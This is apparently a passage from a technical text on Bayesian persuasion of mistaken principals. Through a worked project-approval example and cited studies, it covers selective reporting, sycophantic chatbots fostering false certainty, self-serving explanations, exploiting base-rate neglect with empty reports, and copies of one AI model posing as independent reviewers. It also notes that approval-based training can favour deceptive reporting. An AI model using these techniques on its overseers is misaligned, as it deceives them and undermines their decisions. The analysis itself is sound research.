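The manager in the late-alert example lost money only because she was wrong about how long the agent waited. Mistakes like hers can undo the guarantee even for a principal who applies Bayes' rule perfectly. If she is wrong about the odds, the agent's reporting rule or the meaning of a test result, she still expects her beliefs to average out to her prior, but the agent can shift their actual average and leave her worse off than if she had read nothing.

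### Wrong odds

Suppose the manager believes that 30 projects in 100 are good, but the true figure has fallen to 10, perhaps because the firm has used up its easy ideas. The agent keeps to its old rule and recommends every good project and 3/7 of the bad ones. It therefore recommends 10 good projects and about 39 bad ones. The manager approves all 49, expecting half of them to be good, but only 21% are. She is right about 61 projects in 100, and would have been right about 90 if she had refused them all. If she had known the true rate, she would have approved at most 20% of projects, the prior divided by the threshold.

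The agent doesn't need to know she is mistaken, because the share of bad projects she will tolerate depends only on what she believes. The next table holds the true rate at 10% and varies her belief.

| Good projects, as she believes | Bad projects the agent recommends | Approved | Decisions she gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14.7% | 95.3 in 100 |
| 10% (correct) | 11% | 20% | 90 in 100 |
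| 20% | 25% | 32.5% | 77.5 in 100 |
| 30% | 43% | 48.6% | 61.4 in 100 |
| 40% | 67% | 70% | 40 in 100 |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 10 in 100 |

A manager who is too pessimistic about the odds does better than one who judges them correctly, because the agent has to be more selective to convince her. If the agent underestimates her pessimism, it recommends too many bad projects and she rejects everything, which is still the right decision 90 times in 100. Being too optimistic harms her much more than being too pessimistic.

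The principal can correct the mistake fairly quickly by tracking outcomes. If she follows 20 approved projects to completion, she will find about four good ones. If half of all approved projects were good, as she believes, the chance of finding four or fewer would be 0.6%. A wrong prior therefore does the most damage when results take years to arrive or when each decision is one of a kind.

### When agent and principal start from different priors

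Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, work out what a sender can do when the sender and receiver openly disagree about the odds. They take no position on whose prior is right, but the approval example fits their model if the agent's prior is the true rate of 0.1.

They show that the principal's posterior follows from the agent's by a fixed formula, whatever the agent reports. With two states, her posterior odds equal the agent's posterior odds times the ratio of her prior odds to the agent's. In this example the ratio is (3/7) / (1/9), or about 3.9. After a recommendation, the agent's odds that the project is good are 10 to 38.6, or 0.26. Multiplying by 3.9 gives the principal's odds, which are 1, so her posterior probability is 0.5.

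The agent's own beliefs still average to its prior, but it does not expect the manager's beliefs to average to her prior. With the rule above, it expects her average posterior to be 0.24 instead of 0.3. Alonso and Câmara also show that disagreement gives the agent no new ways to persuade, since each spread of beliefs possible under disagreement corresponds to exactly one possible under a shared prior. Disagreement changes how often the agent expects each report to occur. An agent that disagrees with the manager therefore behaves like one that shares her prior but weights the states differently. In this case it would value approval of a good project at 1/3 and approval of a bad one at 9/7.

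In the earlier budget example, where the manager funds each project in proportion to her posterior, no reporting rule could benefit the agent. That changes if her prior is wrong. If she believes 30% of projects are good but half are, full disclosure raises the average budget from 0.3 to 0.5. If she believes 30% but only 10% are good, full disclosure lowers it to 0.1, and the agent does best to report nothing.

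With three or more states, the agent can usually gain even from a principal who is already too hopeful. In Alonso and Câmara's example, a politician wants a civil servant to work hard on a new policy, and the civil servant puts in effort equal to the benefit he expects. The benefit is 1, 1.5 or 2. The politician gives these values probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, while the civil servant gives them 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50. His expected benefit is 1.7 and hers is 1.1, so she expects revealing the truth to reduce his effort.

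She can instead run a pilot that shows only whether the benefit is exactly 1.5. If it is, his effort falls to 1.5. If it isn't, his effort rises to 1.83. He thinks the second result has a 60% chance, so he expects his effort to stay at 1.7 on average. She thinks it has a 90% chance, so she expects 1.8. The pilot raises the effort she expects because it groups the benefit she considers likely (1) with the one he considers likely (2).

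Alonso and Câmara prove that such a pilot exists for almost every pair of priors if there are at least three states, the receiver's action depends only on the value he expects, and the sender's payoff varies smoothly with that action. This includes cases where a sender who shared the receiver's prior could gain nothing.

A principal may also know how likely each fact is but be wrong about how the facts are correlated. Senkov and Kerman (2024), in *Changing Simplistic Worldviews*, study a company that cares only whether a project is profitable and a consultant who wants the project to go ahead only if it is sustainable. The company knows that 40% of projects are profitable and 65% are sustainable, and assumes that the two are unrelated, which would mean that 26% are both. The true figure is 30%.

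In this case the mistake helps the company. A recommendation to continue now seems less convincing, so the consultant has to recommend 93% of the profitable but unsustainable projects instead of 50%. The company makes the right decision 64% of the time, compared with 60% with a correct prior. Senkov and Kerman prove that the company gains from its mistake exactly when it underestimates the probability of the states where its interests and the consultant's coincide. This matches the table above, where the manager did better when she underestimated the share of good projects.

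### Selected results and a reader who does not suspect selection

A principal with the right prior can still be wrong about how the agent chooses what to report. Suppose a test passes 60% of good projects and 40% of bad ones, and repeated runs are independent. The agent reports three passes for a project to a manager, who assumes it ran only three tests. Three passes are 3.4 times as probable for a good project as for a bad one, so her probability that the project is good rises from 0.3 to 0.59 and she approves it.

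In fact the agent ran ten tests and attached genuine results from three that passed. About 99% of good projects and 83% of bad ones pass at least three of ten tests, so the manager approves 88 of every 100 projects but makes the right decision on only 41 of the 100. Someone who knew about the ten tests would put the probability that such a project is good at 0.34 and reject it.

She could discover the problem by checking how often she gets such good news. If the agent ran three tests per project, about 11% of projects would pass all three, whereas 88% of the projects reported to her show three passes. But a person who gets advice on a single question has no series of reports to check.

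Training can produce agents that report in this way without anyone intending it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) showed that when human evaluators see only part of what an AI system does, training it on their approval can favour behaviour that makes its results look better than they are.

### A chatbot that picks facts to please

Selection has more effect in long conversations. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) model a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to support whatever its user has just said. They were responding to cases in which people came out of long exchanges convinced of outlandish ideas. The Human Line Project had recorded almost 300 such cases. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that 37.5% of the chatbot's messages in one set of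 users' chat logs attributed grand significance to the user.

The user in the model is unsure which of two claims is true and starts at 50%. Each round goes as follows:

1. She voices one of the claims, at random, in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70% sure of a claim, she voices it 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot draws two facts. Each favours the true claim with probability 3/5 and the false one with probability 2/5.
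3. With some probability, the chatbot's rate of sycophancy, it gives the reply that would most strengthen her belief in what she has just voiced. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
4. She updates by Bayes' rule.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each rate of sycophancy from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1, and counted the share in which the user ever became at least 99% sure of the false claim. They did this for a chatbot that could invent facts and for one that could only choose between true ones. The "naive" users took every reply for a true fact picked at random. The "informed" users knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic but not how often. They started by treating every rate as equally likely and updated their beliefs about the rate and the claim together.

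| | Naive user | Informed user |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot can invent facts | False certainty becomes more common as sycophancy rises, and reaches 50% of conversations at a rate of 1 | Far less common; above the level for an impartial chatbot at rates from 0.1 to 0.5, then declining |
| Chatbot selects true facts | Less common than with invented facts, but above the level for an impartial chatbot from a rate of 0.1 | Above the level for an impartial chatbot from a rate of 0.2, and more common than with invented facts |

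Each reply multiplies a naive user's odds by 1.5 in favour of one claim or the other. She becomes 99% certain of the false claim once the replies favouring it outnumber those favouring the true one by 12. With an impartial chatbot, the chance that this ever happens is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%.

A chatbot that always pleases the user and can invent facts gives replies unrelated to the truth. The user's belief then follows whichever opinion she happened to voice early on, and half of all conversations end in false certainty. Chandra and colleagues also tested a chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of what the user had said. It misled naive users less often than the pleasing one at every rate above zero, so the tendency to agree does harm beyond that caused by invented facts.

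A chatbot that only selects among true facts misleads her more slowly. Suppose it is always sycophantic but never invents anything. When she voices the false claim, at least one of its two facts supports that claim 64% of the time. When she voices the true one, both facts support the false claim only 16% of the time. At 50% confidence, she therefore hears support for the false claim in 40% of replies, the same share as from an impartial chatbot. But the share rises with her confidence in the false claim, and above about 71% confidence most replies support it. Her belief then tends to move further from the truth. With the simulation's settings, this implies that she becomes 99% sure of the false claim in about 15% of conversations.

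*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) similarly concludes that a Bayesian who receives confirming evidence becomes more certain without getting closer to the truth. This can happen only if she misunderstands where the evidence comes from. If she knew that the AI's replies depended only on what she had said, they would not change her belief.

Informed users do learn how sycophantic the chatbot is. When the rate of sycophancy is high, they notice that it nearly always agrees with them, discount what it tells them and keep their belief close to 50%, so their risk of false certainty falls. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selected truths mislead informed users more often than inventions do because selection is harder to detect statistically.

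### How often a correctly informed user can be misled

Chandra and colleagues conclude that even an idealised Bayesian is vulnerable, and they compare the result with Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, who sways a judge even though the judge knows his strategy. They do not state the limit on this vulnerability that follows from Ville's inequality, a theorem about fair games.

1. Let the user's odds be her probability for the false claim divided by her probability for the true one. They start at 1, and 99% certainty in the false claim means odds of 99.
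2. Each reply multiplies her odds by a ratio. It is the probability of that reply if the false claim were true, divided by its probability given the actual truth. She works out both by averaging over the kinds of chatbot she thinks possible.
3. Suppose these probabilities are correct. To average the ratio over all replies, we weight each one by its real frequency, which is the bottom half of the ratio. It cancels and leaves the probabilities of the replies if the false claim were true, which add up to at most 1. Her odds therefore never rise on average, whatever has been said before.
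4. Imagine that she stops as soon as her odds reach 99. Her average odds at the end are still at most 1. If she reaches 99 with probability *m*, those cases alone contribute at least 99*m* to the average, so *m* is at most 1/99, or about 1%.

The limit applies to conversations of any length and to any way of selecting or inventing facts that the principal has allowed for. It also generalises the earlier result for the approval example. The manager's prior odds there are 3 to 7 and she approves at even odds, so the same steps show that an agent can get at most 3/7 of the bad projects approved.

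The 1% is an average over the chatbots she thinks possible, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. For a kind of chatbot to which she gives probability *w*, the limit is 1/(99*w*). Chandra and colleagues cite measured sycophancy rates of 50% to 70% for leading models. The informed users in the simulations treat all rates as equally likely, so they give that range a probability of 0.2, and the theorem allows false certainty in up to about 5% of conversations with such chatbots. The simulated figures were lower. According to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, the chart for informed users runs only to 1.5%, while the one for naive users runs to 60%.

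The phrase "even in ideal Bayesians" covers two different situations. Naive users update perfectly but give no weight to what the chatbot is actually doing, so the theorem sets no limit on how often they go wrong. Informed users become 99% sure of something false in at most about one conversation in 100 on average, because a person who is 99% sure should be wrong about one time in 100. Sycophancy can bring their average error rate closer to that limit but can't push it beyond.

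The large effects in the simulations therefore come from misjudging the agent. Chandra and colleagues present warning users as a partial remedy, though in their model it is a strong one. They are right that a small rate still matters at scale, and they quote OpenAI's Sam Altman's point that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. Real users may gain less from a warning than the simulated ones, who work out exactly how far to discount each reply.

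### When the agent supplies the explanation

So far, the agent has controlled which facts the principal sees, but it can also leave the facts alone and influence what she thinks they mean. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study persuaders who do only this. A "model" here is an explanation that assigns a probability to the observed facts in each state. The receiver compares her own explanation with those she has heard and adopts the one that makes the facts most probable given her prior. She then uses it to update her prior by Bayes' rule.

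In an example from the 2019 working paper of the same title, an entrepreneur's first two startups failed and his next three succeeded. An investor who assumes his success rate was the same for all five, and has no prior view about what it is, gives his next startup a 57% chance of success. The entrepreneur tells her that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three count, and her estimate rises to 80%. Her original explanation is true, but she adopts his because the record has a probability of 8.3% under his explanation and only 1.7% under hers.

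The approval example shows how far this can go. Suppose every project takes the earlier test once and the manager sees each result herself. She believes, correctly, that 60% of good projects pass and 40% of bad ones. Her posterior is 0.39 after a pass and 0.22 after a fail, so she rejects everything and is right 70 times in 100. After each result, the agent offers an explanation:

| Result | Explanation | Probability of the result | Her posterior |
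|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Hers: 60% of good projects pass, and 40% of bad ones | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Pass | The agent's: all good projects pass, and 25% of bad ones | 0.475 | 0.63 |
| Fail | Hers: 40% of good projects fail, and 60% of bad ones | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| Fail | The agent's: all good projects fail at first because they attempt more, and 35% of bad ones | 0.545 | 0.55 |

Both of the agent's explanations fit the test results slightly better than hers, so she adopts whichever one she hears and approves every project. She is now right 30 times in 100. Her posterior averages 0.59, nearly twice her prior, although the agent hasn't hidden, invented or selected any facts. Bayes plausibility fails because she changes her reading of the test after seeing the result.

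Insisting on a single explanation for both results would help her. The agent could then keep its first explanation, under which a fail proves that a project is bad. She would approve the 46 projects that pass and judge 60 in 100 correctly, which is still fewer than if she had ignored the agent.

Asking for the explanations in advance would not be enough if the agent could offer several. Aina's *Tailored Stories* shows that a persuader can supply interpretations without knowing what the receiver will observe. The agent could give the manager both explanations before the test, and the first would fit best after a pass and the second after a fail.

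Schwartzstein and Sunderam derive a limit on this kind of persuasion. The principal adopts the agent's explanation only if it makes the facts at least as probable overall as her own explanation does. Even if the agent's explanation makes the facts certain for a good project, Bayes' rule then keeps her posterior at or below her prior divided by the probability of the facts under her own explanation. For a pass, the limit is 0.3/0.46, or about 0.65. If she had thought a pass 80% likely, the limit would be 0.375 and no explanation could win her approval.

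This produces a trade-off between how well an explanation fits the facts and how far it can move her beliefs, because an explanation that makes the facts unsurprising gives her little reason to change her mind. She is easiest to mislead when the facts puzzle her. Randomness therefore helps the persuader, because a noisy record is improbable under the true explanation and the persuader can always find one that fits better. In the startup example, an investor who is open to any explanation could end up 99% confident, even though the true explanation is available to her.

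Extra facts restrict the persuader if they have only one accepted reading, but give him more opportunities to persuade if they are open to interpretation. An AI agent's activity log may contain thousands of entries open to interpretation.

Adding a rival persuader does not reliably reveal the truth either. When persuaders compete, the receiver tends to accept the explanation that best fits the facts, and that explanation usually makes past events look inevitable. She then learns too little from the facts and stays near her prior. That would protect the manager in the approval example, whose prior leads her to reject, but not someone whose prior is badly wrong.

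The theory assumes that people cannot think of explanations themselves and do not take into account that the persuader chose his after seeing the data. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main results still hold qualitatively when receivers are more sceptical of biased persuaders or average over the explanations they hear. The ceiling applies only if the principal will consider every possible explanation. A manager who knows the test well might dismiss the idea that good projects always fail it.

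### Explaining only part of a report

A principal may be unable to interpret a message on her own. In *Strategic Interpretations*, Eliaz, Spiegler and Thysen (2019) study a receiver who cannot tell what any part of a message means without a "dictionary" of accurate statistics on how often particular parts have appeared in each state. The sender chooses which parts to explain.

Suppose each report has three indicators, which can be green or red, and the manager doesn't know what any of them measures. All three are green for a good project, but only one, chosen at random, is green for a bad one. The agent always explains one green indicator, telling her truthfully that it has been green for every good project and a third of the bad ones. Her posterior that the project is good is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7/3), or about 0.56, so she approves.

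She approves every project this way, and is right about 30 of every 100. She could have recognized a bad project from the two red indicators, but she doesn't know how to read them. She also couldn't learn anything from which indicator the agent explains, because the agent is equally likely to explain each one, whether the project is good or bad.

Eliaz and colleagues give a formula for the most the agent can achieve. With a prior of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5, the agent can get 60% approvals with one indicator, as in the basic model, 90% with two, and 100% with three or more. Once the agent can get everything approved, it has no reason to depart from its rule, so it no longer needs to commit to the rule in advance.

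The advantage shrinks if the principal may understand the whole report. With three indicators and an even chance that she can read them all, the agent can win approval at most 70% of the time. Once that chance reaches two thirds, the agent does best to treat her as if she can read them all, and the limit returns to 60%.

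## Mistakes in updating and in choice

The misled principals discussed so far applied Bayes' rule correctly, but to mistaken beliefs about the odds, the agent or the facts. Here the manager has the right prior and knows the agent's reporting rule, but she updates incorrectly, or updates correctly and then chooses carelessly. Some of these mistakes let the agent reduce her payoff far below what a Bayesian is guaranteed, while others force it to tell her more than it would tell a Bayesian.

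### A threshold in the wrong place

In *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, de Clippel and Zhang (2022) show how to find the agent's best rule for a large class of updating mistakes. The class covers anyone whose belief after a report depends only on her prior and on the posterior a Bayesian would hold, not on how the agent words the report or which other reports it might have sent. A distortion function turns the Bayesian posterior into the belief she actually forms. These details come from the 2020 working paper of the same title.

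The concave closure then needs only one change:

1. The posteriors that a Bayesian would hold still average to the prior, whatever the principal makes of them.
2. For each Bayesian posterior, the distortion function gives her actual belief, her belief gives her action, and her action gives the agent's payoff.
3. Plot that payoff against the Bayesian posterior. The concave closure of this new graph, at the prior, is the most the agent can get.

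The most widely used rule of this kind is David Grether's (1980). It raises the likelihood ratio of a report to one power and the prior odds to another, then multiplies the results to give her posterior odds. Bayes' rule is the case where both powers, or weights, are 1. A weight below 1 on the prior is base-rate neglect, and a weight below 1 on the evidence is underreaction, a form of conservatism.

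A manager who gives the prior half weight treats her prior odds of 3 to 7 (0.43) as their square root, 0.65. A report then brings her to even odds if it is only 1.53 times as probable for a good project as for a bad one, whereas a Bayesian would need a ratio of 2.33. She therefore approves any project whose true probability of being good is at least 0.396, although she believes she is applying a threshold of 0.5. The step in the agent's payoff graph moves from 0.5 to 0.396, and the agent's best approval rate rises from 0.3/0.5, or 60%, to 0.3/0.396, or 76%.

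| Weight on the prior | Weight on the evidence | Lowest true probability she approves | Bad projects the agent recommends | Approved | Decisions she gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 43% | 60% | 70 in 100 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 | 65% | 76% | 54 in 100 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 100% | 100% | 30 in 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.40 | 65% | 76% | 54 in 100 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 18% | 43% | 87 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.70 | 18% | 43% | 87 in 100 |
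| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 43% | 60% | 70 in 100 |

The guarantee of 70 correct decisions fails in the second, third and fourth rows, because she approves projects that are only 30% or 40% likely to be good. In the fifth and sixth rows her mistake helps her, because the agent has to leave out most of the bad projects to convince her.

In this example, only the ratio of the weights on the prior and the evidence matters, so the agent can steer a manager who underweights both equally just as far as a Bayesian.

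The harm also depends on the agent adapting to the manager's bias. If the agent kept using the rule that is best against a Bayesian, a manager who neglects the prior would still approve the same 60 projects and be right 70 times. To exploit her bias, the agent has to find out how many bad projects it can recommend, because if it overestimates the bias, it recommends too many and gets none approved. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) points out that earlier work on biased receivers mostly assumes the bias is known. An agent that reports to the same manager hundreds of times can look for the limit by trial and error, and training on approvals would move it in the same direction even if no one had measured her bias.

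### Biases that help the principal

A stubborn person who never changes her mind is the worst possible audience for the agent, and a gullible one who adopts whatever belief a report suggests is the best. De Clippel and Zhang prove that there is no general ranking between these extremes. If two different updating rules in the class they study never map different Bayesian posteriors to the same belief, each rule is strictly better for the agent than the other in some persuasion problem. Bayes' rule is in this class, so any bias of this kind makes a person easier to exploit in some problems and harder to exploit in others.

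In their example of a sender who gains from conservatism, a manager decides who should run a new venture that is equally likely to succeed or fail. She can give it to Abe, to Bob or to nobody, and Abe gathers the information. Abe gets 1 if he runs a success, −2 if he runs a failure and 0 if he does not run it. Her gains and losses are larger with Bob, so she prefers him once she is more than 80% sure of success. Abe therefore wants her to be confident, but never more than 80% confident.

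With a rational manager, Abe does best by bringing her belief in success to exactly 80% in five cases out of eight and to zero in the rest, which gives him an average payoff of 0.25. Suppose instead that her beliefs move only nine tenths of the way from the prior to the Bayesian posterior. Abe can then give her evidence that makes success 83% likely while she still believes 80%, so he can be more truthful without losing the job. He has fewer failures, and his average payoff rises to 0.30.

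This happens because Abe cares about the truth as well as her action. De Clippel and Zhang show that a more conservative receiver of this kind is never better for a sender who cares only about the action, as the agent does in the approval example.

How much such conservatism protects the manager depends on how strong it is. Suppose her belief always stops part of the way between the prior and the Bayesian posterior:

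- If she moves half way, a report must make a project 70% likely to be good before she believes 50%. The agent gets 43% approved and she is right 87 times in 100.
- If she moves only two sevenths of the way, she reaches 50% only when the project is certainly good. The agent has to reveal everything, and she is right every time.
- If she moves any less, no report can convince her. She rejects everything and is right 70 times.

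The last step is abrupt because the approval example has only two states. When quality varies smoothly, the benefit of suspicion rises and falls gradually, as in de Clippel and Zhang's example of a firm selling to a consumer. Suppose a product's value to the consumer is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and not buying is worth 0.6. The firm's best rule against a Bayesian is to recommend the product whenever its value exceeds 0.2. Recommended products are then worth 0.6 on average, so she gains nothing from the advice.

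Suppose instead that her prejudice against the brand lowers all her estimates by a quarter. The firm then has to limit its recommendations to products worth more than 0.6, the cutoff she would choose with full information, and her average payoff rises from 0.60 to its maximum of 0.68. If the prejudice lowers her estimates by 40% or more, she never buys and her payoff is back at 0.60. A prejudice in the product's favour can only hurt her, and if it is strong enough, the firm can sell to her without telling her anything useful.

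### When a yes or no is not enough

An agent can influence a Bayesian principal's decision as much with a yes or no as with any longer report. De Clippel and Zhang show that this fails for many biased principals when there are three or more states. The result then holds only if the distortion function maps straight lines to straight lines, which rules out any version of Grether's rule with a weight on the evidence other than 1.

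A variant of the approval example shows how much a reason can add. The good projects fall into two equal groups, those that save money and those that win customers, each with a prior of 0.15. The manager gives the evidence a weight of 2, so she squares the probability of each report in each state.

If the agent can only say "recommended", it can include 65% of the bad projects and get 76% of all projects approved, as in the table. If it can give a reason, it can get 95% approved. It says "saves money" about every project that does and about 46% of the bad ones, and "wins customers" about every project that does and about another 46% of the bad ones. After "saves money", the squared weights are 0.15 × 1 = 0.15 for a money-saving project and 0.7 × 0.46² ≈ 0.15 for a bad one, so the principal is at even odds and approves. The same is true of "wins customers". She makes the right decision on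 only 35 of every 100 projects.

A Bayesian would not be misled by this, because she would see that either message is more likely to concern a bad project than a good one. The agent never needs more reports than there are states, so three are enough in this example.

### Base-rate neglect, and what happens when reports keep coming

In the classic experiment, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1973) gave people a short description of a man and asked how likely he was to be an engineer. Some were told that the description came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others that it came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Whatever people thought of the description, Bayes' rule requires the first group's odds that he was an engineer to be 5.4 times the second group's. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) reports average answers of 55% and 50%, so the first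 group's odds were only 1.2 times as high. Under Grether's rule, this corresponds to a weight of roughly 0.1 on the prior.

That figure overstates the exposure of a typical manager. Benjamin and colleagues argue from later data, which Dale Griffin and Tversky published in 1992, that people on average underweight both the prior and the evidence. The two errors partly offset each other in the approval example. An experimenter who ignores one error will misjudge the other.

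Benjamin and colleagues assume that a person discounts her existing belief each time she updates, whether it came from a statistic or from an earlier report. They cite experiments with sequences of signals in support. This has odd effects on a manager who gives her existing belief half weight:

- An empty report, equally likely for good and bad projects, raises her belief from 0.30 to 0.40, because it makes her discount the prior and adds nothing in its place.
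- Mildly bad news can also raise it. If a report is 0.7 times as probable for a good project as for a bad one, a Bayesian would fall to 0.23, and she rises to 0.31.
- Good news can lower a high belief. If she is 90% sure and hears something twice as probable for a good project, she falls to 86%.

A persuader who likes the principal's present belief may therefore withhold even favourable evidence, and one who dislikes it may volunteer unfavourable evidence. Benjamin and colleagues find that this holds even when the principal understands the persuader's motives and what his silence may mean.

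How the agent describes the possibilities also matters, because the rule applies separately to each hypothesis the principal has in mind. Suppose a report contains no evidence but lists three ways a project could be good, each with a prior of 0.1, and one way it could be bad, with a prior of 0.7. The square roots of the priors add up to 0.95 for good and 0.84 for bad, so she puts the chance that the project is good at 0.53 and approves everything. If the report instead listed one way of being good and three equally likely ways of being bad, her belief that the project is good would fall to 0.27.

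Kobayashi (2025), in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, gives the sender two reports in a row, in an example with the same prior of 0.3 and threshold of 0.5. Two reports get the sender strictly more than one whenever the receiver underweights the prior, whatever weight she gives the evidence. Working through Kobayashi's formulas shows that the best first report is an empty one. It lifts the manager's belief to 0.40, and the second report then has less work to do. Each further empty report helps again:

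| Reports about each project | Approved | Decisions she gets right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 54 in 100 |
| 2 | 87% | 43 in 100 |
| 3 | 93% | 37 in 100 |
| 5 | 98% | 32 in 100 |

Each extra report looks harmless by itself because it contains no information. But as the agent sends more progress notes, the principal gives less weight to her knowledge that most projects are bad.

Splitting a report makes no difference if the principal's only mistake is to over- or underweight the evidence. Kobayashi concludes that a second report leaves the agent worse off if the principal overweights the prior, but this seems to hold only if the first report doesn't follow the agent's best single-report rule. If the agent uses that rule first and then sends an empty report, a belief of 0.5 stays at 0.5, because even odds stay even at any weight, and a belief of zero stays at zero, so the agent still gets its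 43%.

Conservatism may protect less when reports keep coming. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) studies biased receivers whose beliefs converge on a given posterior if the sender keeps sending information that would bring a Bayesian to it. Benjamin and colleagues find that the beliefs of someone who neglects base rates instead keep fluctuating however much she learns, because her latest evidence always counts most. If a manager gives her existing belief half weight and each report favours a project by a ratio of 1.5, her odds can never exceed 1.5², or 2.25, which is 69% confidence, whereas a Bayesian would be 90% sure after eight such reports.

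If she expects to update correctly in future, she may keep requesting reports that can never make her sure enough to act. Benjamin and colleagues call this a "learning trap" and note that cheaper information can make it worse, which is a concern for anyone whose agent writes reports at almost no cost. Their model also implies that such a person never becomes permanently convinced that a firm is shirking, because recent successes keep outweighing its older record.

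### Copies that pass for independent sources

If a manager asks ten AI reviewers about a project, and all ten run on the same model and read the same files, she may get the same opinion ten times. She commits correlation neglect if she treats the reviews as independent and multiplies their likelihood ratios together.

In the approval example, suppose the reviewers always agree and she understands each one perfectly on its own. With *n* reviewers, the agent can have them recommend every good project and a share (3/7)^(1/*n*) of the bad ones.

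| Identical reports | Bad projects they recommend | Approved | Decisions she gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 60% | 70 in 100 |
| 2 | 65% | 76% | 54 in 100 |
| 3 | 75% | 83% | 47 in 100 |
| 10 | 92% | 94% | 36 in 100 |

In the last row she knows that each reviewer is nearly useless, since it passes 92% of bad projects. But she treats the ten reviewers as independent and calculates that they would all pass a bad project only 43% of the time, so a unanimous recommendation brings her to even odds. In fact all ten pass it 92% of the time. Treating the reviewers as independent is equivalent to giving the evidence a weight of *n*, which is why the second row matches the row for a weight of 2 in the first table.

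She could tell from the record that her reviewers are copies, because ten independent reviewers with these error rates would disagree about 57% of bad projects, and hers never disagree.

An agent that wants only approvals can rely on identical copies of a signal. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022) prove a much stronger result in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, for any finite number of states. Whatever target belief is chosen for each state, even a false one, a sender with enough signals can bring the receiver as close as it likes to the target in every state, with a probability approaching 1. The receiver knows exactly how accurate each signal is, and her only mistake is to think that the signals are independent.

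In the example, two states are equally likely, and a hostile sender wants the principal to be at least two thirds sure of the wrong one. How often the sender can succeed depends on the number of signals.

1. With one signal he succeeds a third of the time. Any message that makes her two thirds sure of a state must be twice as common when that state is true. If he fools her in a share *x* of cases in each state, he must therefore send the accurate message in at least 2*x*, and the two shares can't add up to more than 1.
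2. With two identical signals he succeeds 41% of the time. Each signal alone would make her 59% sure, but she counts it twice and gets to two thirds. Levy and colleagues call this amplification. It lets him use weaker signals, which he can send more often in the wrong state.
3. With any number of identical signals he stays below half, because a signal that favours a state must still be more common when that state is true.
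4. With three signals he reaches half by making them disagree. Each signal is right two thirds of the time. Half the time all three are right. The other half, exactly one is right, and she follows the majority.
5. With ten signals, each right 60% of the time, he succeeds two thirds of the time. In a third of cases all ten are right. In the rest, only four are, and six against four is enough to make her more than two thirds sure of the wrong state.

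Points 4 and 5 use what Levy and colleagues call negative correlation. Each signal has to be right a fixed share of the time, so the sender concentrates the correct signals in a few unanimous cases, where there are more of them than a majority needs, and leaves a narrow wrong majority in all the others. As he adds signals, he can make each one weaker and fool her almost always.

A reader who knew how the signals were linked would never be wrong. In the three-signal version, the number of signals pointing to the first state is one or three when that state is true and zero or two when it is false, so the count reveals the state. A reader who did not know about the link would form a false belief from the same signals in half of all cases.

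Base-rate neglect can at worst make the manager approve every project, which leaves her right 30 times in 100. Correlation neglect can push her accuracy close to zero, because a hostile agent that controlled enough linked reports could get her to approve nearly every bad project and reject nearly every good one.

Levy and colleagues describe their result as a worst case, in which the sender commits to the pattern, has as many signals as he needs, and faces someone who suspects no link between them. They cite laboratory experiments by Erik Eyster and Georg Weizsäcker, Ido Kallir and Doron Sonsino, and Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann that document correlation neglect, as well as work by Pietro Ortoleva and Erik Snowberg on how it shapes political views. A manager who has been told that her reviewers share a model is in a better position than someone with no reason to suspect a link, so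 we can't infer from these findings how much she would neglect the correlation.

De Clippel and Zhang also consider a less dangerous mistake, in which a person works out a separate posterior from each section of a report and takes the average. Ten copies of a section then have the same effect as one. Across the possible reports, her beliefs still average to her prior, so the agent can't get more than 60% of projects approved.

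### Small slips in choosing

The mistakes so far have been systematic. A principal may also update well enough but, through haste or a rough estimate, choose an action slightly worse than the best one. In *Persuading a Behavioral Agent*, Chen and Lin (2023) study a receiver who may choose any action that is at most a small amount *γ* worse than the best available at her posterior. They consider both the choices that are best for the sender and those that are worst.

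They prove that the sender's best payoff changes by at most *γ* divided by the product of the prior probability of the least likely state and the smallest loss from choosing wrongly when the state is known. In the approval example this bound is *γ*/0.3, so with *γ* at 0.03, the approval rate can move at most ten percentage points from 60%. A direct calculation gives a much smaller change. If her slips favour the agent, she approves at a posterior of 0.485 and the approval rate is 62%. If they go against it, the agent has to bring her to 0.515 and the rate is 58%.

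In the proof, the sender follows its usual rule most of the time, and with a small probability it recommends whatever is best for the receiver. Each recommendation is then clearly right for her instead of barely right, so a mistake of size *γ* no longer changes what she does, and the sender's payoff falls only slightly.

The principal's guarantee weakens just as gradually. On average, her payoff falls at most *γ* below her uninformed payoff. Chen and Lin show that if her posterior is wrong by at most *ε*, her choice is within 2*ε* of the best. If she overestimates the chance that a project is good by up to five percentage points, she therefore loses at most ten correct decisions in 100. Against an agent that knows of the error, she loses about seven, since the agent gets 67% of projects approved and she is right 63 times in 100.

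Base-rate neglect fits the same formula. If the principal gives the prior half weight, she overestimates a recommended project by about ten points. She can then lose up to 21 correct decisions, and actually loses 16. Her loss therefore grows gradually with the size of her error, whether that error is random or systematic. Correlation neglect is so damaging because the error grows without limit as the number of reports increases.

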